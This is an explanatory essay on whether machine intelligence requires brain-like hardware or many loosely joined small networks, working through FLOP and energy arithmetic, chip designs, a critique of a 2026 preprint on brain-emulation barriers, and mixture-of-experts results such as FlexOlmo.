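# Whether machine intelligence needs special neural hardware or many connected small networks

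## What the question asks and how computers run neural networks

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The large language models behind today's chat assistants are neural networks, and they run mostly on digital chips in data centres. The brain inspired neural networks, and researchers have long disagreed about which machines should run them. Some hold that ordinary computers are unsuited to them, and that significant machine intelligence will need either chips built like a brain or many small networks joined together. Others reply that mass-produced parallel chips in a data centre are enough, and that training one network over slow links between small machines could take longer than a human life.

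This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Neural hardware", "needed", "many small networks" and "intelligence" each have several meanings, and a claim can be plainly true under one meaning but doubtful under another.

### One layer, worked through

In a network layer where every input connects to every output, each connection has its own weight, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights. To find one output, the computer multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Computing all 1,000 outputs takes a million multiply-and-add operations, or two million FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The outputs then become the inputs to the next layer, and this repeats until the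 last layer produces the answer. The whole process is called the forward pass. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, which is why much of the argument about hardware is about matrix multiplication.

Training adjusts the weights in steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. In each step the computer runs the forward pass on a batch of examples and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It then works back from the last layer to the first. This backward pass produces the gradient, a list with one number per weight for how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. At the example layer the computer calculates how the loss depends on the million weights and how it depends on the 1,000 inputs. The layer below needs the second result to compute its own gradient. Each result takes about as many operations as the forward pass. How To Scale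 Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook that engineers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives the general count as two FLOP per weight for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, or six in total. The update then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The rule of six scales up well. If a text model reads its data in tokens (words or pieces of words), training takes roughly

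FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, so training it took about a trillion FLOP per token. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the whole training run. Inference, which means using a finished network, needs only the forward pass.

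### The conventional computer and the chips that depart from it

In the design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, a memory holds both the data and the program, and a separate processor fetches what it needs over a channel called the bus. According to Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) in *Neuromorphic Computing*, the standard complaint against this design is that processors became faster and memories larger, but everything still had to pass through the bus. This problem is called the memory bottleneck.

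At two bytes per weight, the example layer's million weights fill two megabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads its main memory at about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs about 989 trillion FLOP a second at its peak, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Fetching the weights therefore takes about 600 nanoseconds, while the arithmetic for one input takes about two, so a chip that handled one input at a time would be idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip instead fetches the weights once and uses them on a batch of some 300 inputs, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Training always has a batch available, and so does a service with many users. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counts this dependence on batches among the real differences between chips and brains, since a brain remains efficient while handling one stream of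 experience. In a brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength is also where the signal passes. A digital neuron usually has no physical location of its own. It is a set of instructions that a processor executes using weights fetched from memory.

Engineers have moved away from the general-purpose design by degrees, and each move gives up some generality.

General processors (CPUs) can run any program and cope well with branching logic, where the next instruction depends on the last result. They do comparatively little arithmetic at once.

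Engineers first made GPUs for graphics. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different pieces of data, which works well for matrix multiplication but badly for programs with many special cases. According to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026), GPUs still run into the memory bottleneck whenever they read from off-chip memory. Newer GPUs also have units that only do matrix arithmetic.

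**AI accelerators** devote most of their design to matrix arithmetic. The best-known is Google's TPU, built around a grid of multipliers that pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. Ironwood, the 2025 model, has four grids of 512 × 512 for 8-bit numbers, or slightly more than a million multipliers, about one for every weight in the example layer. Sceptics warned at the start that a chip so closely fitted to the networks of its day would soon be out of date. Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google and have an interest in the answer, report that the same basic layout has lasted through five generations, even as Google's own workload went from 61% simple layered networks in 2016 to 74% Transformers, the design behind language models, in 2026. Specialisation still makes the chips less flexible. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes a sharp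 drop in speed when a model's working data slightly exceeds a TPU's on-chip memory, and trouble with inputs whose size keeps changing.

**In-memory chips** do the arithmetic inside the cells that hold the weights. In a typical design, each weight is stored as the electrical resistance of a cell in a grid. Input voltages are applied along the rows, the current through each cell is the product of voltage and conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the currents add up along the columns. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid could in principle carry out the example layer's million operations in one step, without moving a weight. However, Xu and colleagues point out that other operations need ordinary digital circuits, that converting signals back and forth uses up part of the gain, and that rewriting the weights is often slow. Slow rewriting matters a great deal for training, which changes the weights at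 every step.

**Neuromorphic chips** have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, usually with memory and computation in the same place. Many run networks whose units stay silent until they send a brief pulse. These chips use area for storage and message routing that a GPU uses for dense arithmetic. According to Xu and colleagues, they do well when few units are active at a time and lose their advantage when most are. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, concede that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI. Their chip is a hybrid with 152 small processing elements, each with an ordinary processor, local memory and a matrix multiplication unit.

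The phrase "hardware built for neural networks" is ambiguous. If it includes AI accelerators, some leading systems already use special neural hardware. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, for example. GPUs with matrix units would then be a borderline case. If the phrase covers only neuromorphic and in-memory chips, the claim that intelligence needs such hardware is much stronger, and the two camps disagree about this stronger claim. The success of TPUs does not support it, because a TPU keeps most of its weights in separate memory and fetches them, much as a GPU does.

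### Needed in what sense, and for what

Any digital computer with enough memory and time can do the multiplications in a neural network, so the claim that machine intelligence *needs* brain-like hardware is hard to defend for neural networks as such, if it means that intelligence is impossible on anything else. A digital computer can also imitate a network of spiking units, and Jung and colleagues note that researchers run such networks on GPUs in many applications. To defend the claim, one would have to argue that intelligence depends on something in the physical working of a brain that no calculation can reproduce. Jung and colleagues write that the difference in construction between conventional machines and the brain may limit the machines' ability to reach human-like intelligence, but the numbers they add concern speed and energy per operation, not whether such intelligence is possible.

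A more modest claim is that intelligence is impossible on other hardware within a practical time. This can be true even when the calculation is simple. At its peak speed, a single H100 would take ten years to do the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3's training run. A full Ironwood system of 9,216 chips would take about four hours at the peak rate that Jouppi and colleagues give. So training at that scale needs many arithmetic units working at once, but nothing in this calculation requires them to resemble neurons. Real runs fall short of peak speed, and recent ones are far larger than GPT-3's.

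Last, a speaker may mean that intelligence is too expensive without the special hardware. This depends on prices, electricity and who is paying, so it can be true for a battery-powered robot but not for a data centre, and it can change from one decade to the next. One working system on ordinary chips is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is impossible without special hardware, but not the claim that it is too expensive.

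All three senses of "need" depend on what the hardware is needed for. Supporters of brain-like chips sometimes measure progress in neurons. SpiNNaker2 simulates more than 150,000, Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 simulates up to a million, and a human brain has about 86 billion. These counts are a poor measure of intelligence because they treat a simplified unit on a chip as equal to a living cell with thousands of synapses, and they don't measure what the system can do. A better measure is performance on long, varied tasks that employers pay people to do.

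Researchers have begun to build tests of this kind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, draws its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who have 14 years' experience on average. The median task in its public set takes an expert an estimated 2.34 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, which bring the total to 80 occupations. The added tasks have a median length of 4.0 hours and a median of six reference files, compared with one file for the typical GDPval task. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses remote work to measure automation. Half a working day is still short compared with a project that lasts for weeks, so these tests cover the lower end of "long".

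The choice of test can also affect the answer. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the brain's remaining advantages are learning continuously from experience and reacting immediately in an unpredictable physical world. A test made of files and deliverables measures little of either ability. Someone who wants a robot that learns to work in a new kitchen in an afternoon could reasonably choose a different test and reach a different conclusion about the hardware.

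### Many small networks, and the links between them

The proposal to join many small networks can also be read in different ways. In one reading, engineers split the training of a single network over many machines. They may use data parallelism, in which every machine holds the whole network and trains on different data. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that each GPU can then run its forward and backward passes independently but has to exchange results before the weights change. Or they may use model parallelism, in which each machine holds one part of the network. Two machines could each store 500,000 of the example layer's weights, and would have to combine partial results on every pass. From outside, this can look like many small networks, but the machines are training one network.

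Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many separate blocks and a router sends each token to a few of them, typically two. The blocks and the router train together as one network, so the design's success is also weak evidence that small networks made separately would do as well.

A different proposal is to train several networks independently and combine them afterwards, for instance by having them vote on an answer or by averaging their outputs. The machines then have nothing to exchange until the networks are combined. In a third arrangement, AI agents send one another messages in ordinary text. An agent is a program that uses a trained network to carry out tasks in several steps. No weights need to change, and each agent may use a very large network, so a "society of agents" could contain no small networks.

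In practice, these arrangements differ in how much data they move and how often. Under data parallelism, each machine sends an update for every weight at each training step, which is two megabytes for the example layer without compression. A page of text sent between two agents is a few thousand bytes. The table shows how long two megabytes take to cross four kinds of link, given each link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second. The first three bandwidths are for a TPU v5p system and come from How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*; the home connection is an illustration.

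| Link | Bandwidth (bytes per second) | Time for 2 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own main memory | 2.8 trillion | 0.7 microseconds |
| Chip to neighbouring chip | 100 billion | 20 microseconds |
| Host machine to data-centre network | 25 billion | 80 microseconds |
| Home connection, 100 megabits per second | 12.5 million | 0.16 seconds |

The time grows by a factor of more than 200,000 from top to bottom, and a real network has many thousands of times as many weights as such a layer.

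Latency is the time even the shortest message takes to arrive. A transfer takes roughly the latency plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth. The same chapter gives an example on a smaller TPU system, where a 17-megabyte array has to cross six links and each link adds a microsecond of delay. The first byte arrives after about six microseconds, and the whole array takes about a millisecond, assuming each chip receives all of it before passing it on. Links with more bandwidth would shorten the total time but not the six microseconds. A signal in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message between machines 6,000 kilometres apart needs at least 30 milliseconds each way. That delay would hardly matter to an agent waiting for a colleague's reply, but it would slow every exchange between two machines that share the layers of one network, which have to exchange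 results several times in each training step.

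## The case that conventional computers are the wrong machines

The case against conventional computers is mostly that they are inefficient at moving data. John Backus, the IBM researcher who created the programming language Fortran, named the problem in a 1977 lecture, printed the following year, in which he objected to "pushing vast numbers of words back and forth through the von Neumann bottleneck". A word is the small, fixed-size piece of data that a processor handles at one time. Backus was mainly unhappy about software, because programming languages had copied the machine and forced programmers to describe every calculation as a long series of one-word changes to memory. In *Function-level computing* (1982), he argued that the hardware was also a problem, because a conventional machine works on one word at a time even when thousands need the same operation, and so cannot make good use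 of the extra circuits that fit on newer chips.

One of Backus's examples was the calculation that a neural network layer repeats for every output, which multiplies two lists together pair by pair and adds up the products. He had in mind the prices and quantities on a bill. He also described a machine that would do better, which Gyula Mago was designing at the University of North Carolina. It is a tree of small processors, or cells. The bottom cells store and process data, while the cells above them pass messages and do simple sums. To divide every number in a list by the sum of the list's squares, each bottom cell squares its own number, the cells above add the squares on the way up, and the total travels back down so that every bottom cell can divide at once. Mago imagined up to a million cells, enough to give each weight in the example layer its own cell.

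*Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a set of notes apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected to Backus within months of his lecture. In McCarthy's view, parallelism solves the bottleneck, and programmers can write parallel programs in the old notation as well as in the new one. Computing has largely followed this approach. A GPU does thousands of operations at once and its memory channel delivers trillions of bytes a second, so the complaint about speed is much weaker than it was in 1977. But a neural network's weights still have to move from memory to the processor, which uses energy.

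### Where the energy goes

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, made energy central to the argument and gave neuromorphic engineering its name. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient than a microprocessor of the day, which did about 10 million operations a second on one watt. He expected engineers to improve efficiency by another factor of 100 before transistors reached their physical limits, but even then a digital machine would need 10 megawatts to process information as fast as one human brain.

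Mead blamed the inefficiency of digital computers on the way engineers used transistors, not on the physics of silicon. A transistor controls its current with large populations of electrons, much as a nerve membrane does with large populations of molecular channels, and the energy needed to switch one transistor was already heading towards the level that nervous systems achieve. But a digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. A factor of 100 came from the wires, since most of the energy went into charging the wire between two transistors. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that a typical design switched for each operation.

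Digital chips can also reduce the wiring loss by keeping data close to where it is used. Mead reported that such designs had cut power by 10 to 100 times. To recover the other factor, engineers would have to give up binary logic and use the physics of the device to do the calculation. For example, currents that flow into one wire add up by themselves, whereas a digital adder needs many logic gates.

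Mead's main example was a silicon retina built by his colleague Misha Mahowald. Each pixel connects to its six neighbours through electrical resistances, and the voltages in the grid settle at a weighted average of the light nearby. The pixel then outputs the difference between its own light and that average, which brings out edges in the image. The chip does this without fetching weights or multiplying binary numbers. Mead estimated that each operation took about 10,000 times less energy than in a digital design made with the same technology, but still 100,000 times more than in the brain. However, the retina did only one simple, fixed job, and Mead himself called the systems of that time rudimentary.

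Mead's forecast for digital chips was far too pessimistic. The limit he expected works out at about a billionth of a joule per operation. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and, at its peak speed, uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, making it some 1,400 times more efficient. Ten H100s, drawing 7 kilowatts, could perform as many operations per second as he expected to require 10 megawatts. The comparison is rough, since a 16-bit FLOP differs from an operation on a 1990 microprocessor, but the improvement removes most of the efficiency gap that made his conclusion look unavoidable.

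Part of the improvement came from following the first half of his advice. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, describes how Google came to design its TPU. Google's engineers had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks on ordinary processors recognising the speech, the company would need twice as many data centres. The TPU's designers report that, with its neighbour-to-neighbour layout, it did 30 to 80 times more operations per unit of energy than the CPUs and GPUs of its generation. Mead treats this history as a sign that ordinary neural network hardware and brain-inspired hardware are converging. A sceptic could use it to argue that engineers can get much of the benefit of locality without leaving digital electronics.

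### The energy cost of one layer

The example layer of a million weights shows how large the remaining problem is. Its weights take up two megabytes, or 16 million bits. On recent chips, a 16-bit FLOP uses about 0.15 picojoules in the arithmetic circuits, while sending one bit across a chip uses about 0.6 picojoules and reading one bit from separate memory chips uses about 5.

| Work for one input to the layer | Calculation | Energy |
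|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 million FLOP × 0.15 pJ | 0.3 microjoules |
| Moving the weights across the chip | 16 million bits × 0.6 pJ | 9.6 microjoules |
| Reading the weights from off-chip memory | 16 million bits × 5 pJ | 80 microjoules |

Reading the weights from off-chip memory therefore takes about 270 times as much energy as using them in arithmetic. Moving weights across the whole chip takes about 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic. If the arithmetic is instead assumed to use 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, the figure for the whole H100, the ratio for off-chip memory falls to just under 60.

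The imbalance is old, and engineers often trace comparisons like this one to a 2014 conference address by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. They commonly credit him with the figure of 640 picojoules for reading 32 bits from off-chip memory, or 20 picojoules a bit. At that rate, reading the layer's weights would have taken 320 microjoules. The energy needed to read memory has since fallen to about a quarter of that.

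Reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights from memory once takes 14 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 joules. A machine that wrote 30 tokens a second for a single user would spend 420 watts on reading weights and less than 2 on arithmetic. These figures assume that the machine uses each weight once per fetch. Batching uses each fetched weight for several inputs, which reduces both the energy per input and the time spent waiting for memory, and defenders of ordinary chips rely heavily on this. The energy argument is therefore strongest for machines that process a single stream of input, such as robots or hearing aids.

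Mead (2022) estimated the power needed to run a network of a trillion weights 30 times a second. A digital chip that held all the weights itself, stored them in very few bits and reused each one 32 times would need about 1.5 watts, and 10 to 100 times more if the weights sat on separate memory chips. An analogue chip that stored each weight as electric charge inside a transistor could use 10,000 times less power than the digital chip. Mead also lists the risks of the analogue design. Noise builds up as signals pass from layer to layer, so the chip would have to clean them up every few layers. Transistors also vary, and the differences matter more as transistors shrink. Loading a network requires adjusting and re-reading every weight until it is right. When Mead wrote, engineers had tried the approach only at small scale.

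### The comparison with the brain

Supporters of brain-like hardware can point to the brain, a generally intelligent machine that runs on about 20 watts. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint by Jyotiprakash Mishra, collects the usual figures. Each of the brain's 86 billion neurons sends signals to about 7,000 others. The brain stores its weights in its synapses, so it doesn't have to fetch them from elsewhere. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and silent neurons need little communication. The brain's wiring runs in three dimensions and includes some 150,000 kilometres of insulated fibres beneath the cortex, while the transistors on an ordinary chip lie in one flat layer.

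How efficient this makes the brain depends on how often its neurons fire, and estimates differ widely. Mishra uses an average of once a second in one place and once every ten seconds in another, while Mead assumed that each synapse receives about ten pulses a second. The table below shows what each assumption implies for 600 trillion synapses. For a digital machine, it assumes one FLOP per synaptic event, at 0.7 picojoules each. The last column gives the energy to read and write eight bytes per event in off-chip memory, at 5 picojoules a bit, assuming no data is reused.

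| Firings per neuron per second | Synaptic events per second | Brain's energy per event | Digital arithmetic | Digital memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 trillion | 0.33 pJ | 43 watts | 19 kilowatts |
| 1 | 600 trillion | 0.033 pJ | 430 watts | 190 kilowatts |
| 10 | 6,000 trillion | 0.0033 pJ | 4.3 kilowatts | 1.9 megawatts |

On these assumptions a digital chip's arithmetic uses between 2 and 200 times as much energy as the whole brain, and its memory traffic uses between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much. This is good evidence for Backus and Mead's complaint, since nearly all of the gap comes from separating memory from processing and very little from using binary arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the calculation assumes that a machine has to copy the brain synapse by synapse. A synapse may do more or less than one FLOP's worth of useful work when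 a pulse arrives. Nobody knows the figure, and an engineered network does not have to match it.

The brain and the data centre also do different work. A brain runs one body in real time, whereas a data centre may train one network for months and then serve millions of people with it. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years. GPT-3's training run would take about 62 megawatt-hours at the H100's best efficiency, and the real run, on older chips, took more. The brain looks at least twelve times better by this measure. But in those thirty years a person learns to walk, see and judge other people, none of which GPT-3 can do, and reads only a tiny fraction of the text that GPT-3 was trained on. A trained network, unlike a person's learning, can also be copied to any number of machines. Either can therefore look more efficient, depending on what the energy is divided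 by.

The brain's 20-watt power use proves that general intelligence is physically possible on little power, but not that silicon built to resemble a brain would be as efficient, or that the resemblance is what matters for efficiency.

### Mishra's three barriers

Mishra goes further than Backus or Mead and tries to turn the comparison into formal limits. In a March 2026 preprint, which the server marks as not peer-reviewed, he argues that there are three barriers to emulating a brain on conventional hardware, and that ordinary progress in chip-making will not remove them soon.

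The wiring barrier comes from geometry, which limits how much data can cross between two equal halves of a machine in one step. If N units are packed into a solid block, this capacity grows as N^(2/3), like the area of the cut face, but if they lie on a flat sheet, it grows only as N^(1/2), like the length of the cut edge. The ratio is N^(1/6). Mishra multiplies this ratio by each neuron's 7,000 connections and concludes that a flat chip has to make at least that many extra data movements, up to a constant factor, at each step of the emulation.

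The geometry is standard, but the numbers Mishra draws from it are unreliable. His abstract gives the overhead as N^(2/3) times the number of connections, but the body gives it as N^(1/6) times that number, which is about 290,000 times smaller for a brain. He gives the sixth root of 86 billion as 660, when it is about 66. The factor of 7,000 is also hard to justify, since a machine can send a single message across the boundary and make the copies on the far side. The ratio itself supports only a possible slowdown of up to about 66 times for traffic that crosses the middle of a flat chip, and even this assumes that the network needs as much long-distance traffic as a solid block could carry.

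Mead had already argued in 1990 that the flatness of silicon was no serious obstacle. If every neuron had wires as long as the whole brain, a bigger brain would soon be nothing but wire. Brains avoid this by keeping most connections short. Mead calculated that if the number of wires falls as the inverse square of their length, the area each neuron needs in a flat sheet grows only with the logarithm of the sheet's size. He found that the same rule holds for a solid structure, so a third dimension lets a neuron reach more partners without changing how the wiring scales. He also noted that the human cortex is itself a sheet, about a metre on each side and a millimetre thick when stretched out. The chips in a data centre are also connected in three dimensions, by cables that run between them in every direction.

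Mishra's bandwidth barrier is the gap between how fast a brain simulation would need to move data and how fast memory can move it. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, and each firing updates 7,000 synapses at eight bytes per update, memory has to carry about 4.8 quadrillion bytes a second, about 1,400 times what one H100 GPU can manage. At one firing every ten seconds the gap is still 140 times, and Mishra estimates that memory would need 20 to 30 years to close it at its historical rate of improvement.

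This timetable matters only if a single chip has to do the whole job, which the argument doesn't require. Mishra estimates that the synapses need 400 trillion bytes of storage, which would fill the memory of about 5,000 H100s. Together those chips have more than three times the bandwidth he says is needed. His better point is that the updates are scattered across memory, and GPUs reach only 1 to 10% of their peak speed on scattered data. Allowing for this, the emulation would need roughly 14,000 to 140,000 chips. One full Ironwood system already has 9,216. Mishra's own estimate is 10,000 to a million GPUs. He calls a cluster of that size impractical, which is a judgement about cost.

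His most serious error is in the energy barrier. He divides 700 watts by 10 trillion operations a second and takes the energy of one operation on an H100 to be 60 picojoules. The chip's peak rate is about a hundred times higher, so the figure should be near 0.7. At the 100 trillion synaptic operations a second he assumes, the arithmetic would then need about 70 watts instead of the 6 kilowatts he reports. The gap between silicon and brain, which he puts at 300 times and expects to take 40 years to close, would shrink to less than 4 times.

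The energy used for memory access still supports part of the conclusion. Mishra attributes to Horowitz a figure of 640 picojoules per 64-bit access, which is half the energy per bit of the more common version. Even so, one such access per operation comes to 64 kilowatts, close to the bottom of his range of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts. The abstract gives only the 6 megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100s at full power would draw 3.5 megawatts, so the top of the range is not absurd for today's GPUs, but that is because of the number of chips needed to hold the synapses, not the energy formula.

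Mishra's alternative is to stack layers of neuromorphic circuits and connect distant parts with light. His target is a billion neurons on at most 500 watts, with each synaptic operation using 5 picojoules or less. At that power limit, 86 billion neurons would use up to 43 kilowatts, about 2,000 times what a human brain uses and not far below his lowest estimate for conventional hardware. He acknowledges that the design is speculative and that nobody has yet worked out how to remove the heat from a stack of more than ten layers.

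### Efficiency and possibility

This case is almost entirely about efficiency. Backus wanted machines that were faster and easier to program, and he never suggested that there were things conventional machines could not compute. Mead wrote that electronics could emulate anything the nervous system does once engineers understood the principles behind it. He was defending analogue chips, but the remark counts against the idea that intelligence depends on living tissue. Mishra uses the strongest language of the three, such as "architectural incompatibilities", and his subtitle refers to barriers to artificial general intelligence. But his limitations section states that the barriers are lower bounds on resources and that a large enough GPU cluster could overcome them. He adds that his analysis does not cover other routes to general intelligence, such as larger language models.

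This concession leaves a gap in the argument. Mishra argues that emulating a brain on GPUs is very expensive, but does not try to show that a machine must emulate a brain to be intelligent. Without that premise, it does not follow that intelligence needs other hardware. A critic could accept all three barriers, with the arithmetic corrected, and still pursue machine intelligence by building language models in data centres.

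*Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among recent work to claiming that conventional computers cannot do something, though the claim concerns where a machine can operate. It surveys networks that compute with light, fluids, chemical reactions, mechanical parts or living tissue. Fischer and colleagues agree with Backus that moving data takes a large share of the time and energy in conventional machines. They also list abilities that they think ordinary electronics cannot provide alone, such as a chemical network that senses a disease marker inside the body and responds without converting it to an electrical signal. That is an advantage for a medical device, but it does not bear on whether a data centre can reason. They present these systems as a complement to digital chips, and find that no single material is best across the measures they compare.

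The usual method of training a network needs a backward pass, which most physical systems have no natural way to run. Engineers therefore often train a digital model of the device on a conventional computer and copy the finished weights across. Small differences between the model and the real device can spoil the result, so each device may need its own calibration.

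## The case for many small networks joined together

While neuromorphic engineers copy the brain's circuits, other researchers have copied its organisation, on the theory that a mind is a collection of simple parts and intelligence comes from how they work together. If they are right, machine intelligence may not require one enormous network trained in a data centre. Many small networks on ordinary machines might be enough, as long as they need to exchange only a little data.

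### Minsky's society and the brain's wiring

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents. Each is about as simple as a subroutine in a computer program, and intelligence appears only when many of them join in "certain very special ways". Minsky also thought that no central part of a mind oversees the rest. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes his view that each part of the brain is connected to some others and gets some idea of what they are doing, but that "there's no place that knows everything".

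Minsky himself says the book contains nothing very technical, and it does not describe a machine that anyone could build and test. The evidence for his idea comes mainly from the brain, whose regions specialise. A stroke in one part of the left frontal lobe can leave a person barely able to speak but still able to understand much of what others say. The brain's wiring is also sparse. A neuron connects to only about one in 12 million of the others, mostly those nearby.

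The two halves of the cortex communicate mostly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, or one for every 80 cortical neurons. If each fibre carries one to ten pulses a second and each pulse counts as one bit, the bundle carries 25 to 250 megabytes a second. That is 2 to 20 times the capacity of a 100-megabit home connection, and at most a hundredth of the capacity of a host machine's link to its data-centre network. Some people with severe epilepsy have had the bundle surgically cut, and they can still walk, talk and reason, although they often cannot name an object shown only to the right half of the brain.

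So specialised parts can apparently cooperate over a fairly narrow link, at least in a mature brain, but it is unclear whether they could learn that way. Nobody knows how a brain decides which synapses to change, so nobody knows how much its regions must exchange to learn. The two halves also grow up in one body and have the same experiences. One bit per pulse may also be an underestimate, because the timing of a pulse can carry information.

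### Mixture of experts

Neural network researchers built a simple divided system in 1991. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from a practical problem: when one network has to learn several different tasks, changing a weight to improve one task often makes another worse. They proposed to train several small networks, called experts, along with a gate, another small network that decides how much to rely on each expert for a given input. For an input x, the output is

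y = g₁(x) f₁(x) + g₂(x) f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) fₙ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its share. The gate gives each expert a score, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the shares are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Whether the experts specialise depends on how the training measures their error. Suppose the correct answer is 1, two experts answer 0 and 2, and the gate weights them equally. The blended answer is 1, so an error measured on the blend is zero and training changes neither expert, even though both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues instead measured each expert's own squared error and averaged these errors using the gate's weights, which gives an error of 1 in this example. Each expert then has to produce the whole answer itself, and the gate learns to give more weight to the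 expert with the smaller error.

In their experiments they used a refined version,

error = −log [g₁ exp(−½d₁²) + … + gₙ exp(−½dₙ²)],

where dᵢ is the distance between expert i's answer and the correct one. This speeds up specialisation at the start of training. If two experts have equal shares and are 2 and 3 units from the answer, the simple average pushes the worse expert harder, in the ratio 3 to 2. The refined error pushes the better expert about eight times as hard as the other, so it soon takes over that kind of example.

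In a small test, Jacobs and colleagues compared mixtures of four or eight very simple experts with single networks that had about as many weights. The systems learned to classify recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, with each sound described by two numbers. Every system classified 90% of the test examples correctly, but the mixtures learned faster, needing about 1,100 passes through the training data compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the single networks. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with practically no share of the work.

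Developers of both open and closed language models have since adopted the design at scale, with blocks inside each layer as the experts and the router as the gate. In the form that *EMO* (2026) describes, the layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router's shares, and adds the outputs of some shared experts that process every token. Developers also add a penalty to the loss when the router uses the experts unevenly, which keeps most of them from falling idle as they did in 1991. The main attraction is that a network can have many more weights without a matching increase in arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for each token.

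Such a model is weak evidence for loosely joined networks because its parts usually train together. Its training also depends on very fast links between chips. Suppose a mixture had 32 layers, represented each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, and kept its experts in distant cities. In each layer the token's numbers would travel to an expert and back, and the gradient would make the same trips in the backward pass, so each training step would involve 128 crossings. At 30 milliseconds each, the delay alone would be almost four seconds. A batch of 4 million tokens would also move more than 4 trillion bytes, even if each token used only one expert per layer. In a data centre, 512 chips sending 100 billion bytes a second each could move that much in less than a tenth of a second.

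### Experts trained apart

Better evidence comes from experiments that train the experts separately and join them afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, designed one such system, *FlexOlmo*, for organisations that have useful data but cannot share it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary network of 7 billion weights on public text. A data owner copies this network, adds to each layer a second expert that starts as a copy of the block already there, and trains only the new experts, on 50 billion tokens of private data. Since every owner's experts learn to work alongside the same public network, they also work fairly well with each other. The router holds a separate list of numbers for each expert and scores each token against every list. The experts can therefore be merged by copying them into a single network and stacking their lists.

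Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners. In a comparison with four experts (public text, mathematics, code and educational text), the average scores over 24 tasks were as follows.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public network alone | 36.9 |
| Separately trained networks, weights averaged | 39.6 |
| Separately trained networks, outputs averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, merged with no further training | 46.7 |
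| FlexOlmo, with brief router training on public data | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained mixture, same training FLOP, half the data | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained mixture, twice the training FLOP, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo, whose experts were trained separately, scored a few points lower than a mixture trained on all the data with twice as much computation, but no lower than one trained with the same amount. With eight experts, it scored 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public network and 47.6 for averaging the outputs.

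Training required very little communication. At two bytes per weight, the public network is 14 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to download over a 100-megabit home connection. One owner's finished experts have about 4.3 billion weights in total and would take less than 12 minutes to send back. Nothing has to be sent in between. Computation is more of an obstacle. At an estimated six FLOP per weight per token, training one owner's experts takes up to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 40 days on a single H100 at peak speed. A hospital or university department with a few GPUs could manage that, but someone with a laptop could not.

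The public network is the main weakness of this result as evidence for small networks. Shi and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens with 512 H100s for three days, twenty times as many tokens as any one owner used. The experts also need it during their own training. When the team skipped the step in which experts train alongside the fixed public network, the merged system scored only 38.8, barely above the public network alone, and its mathematics score fell from about 50 to 19.

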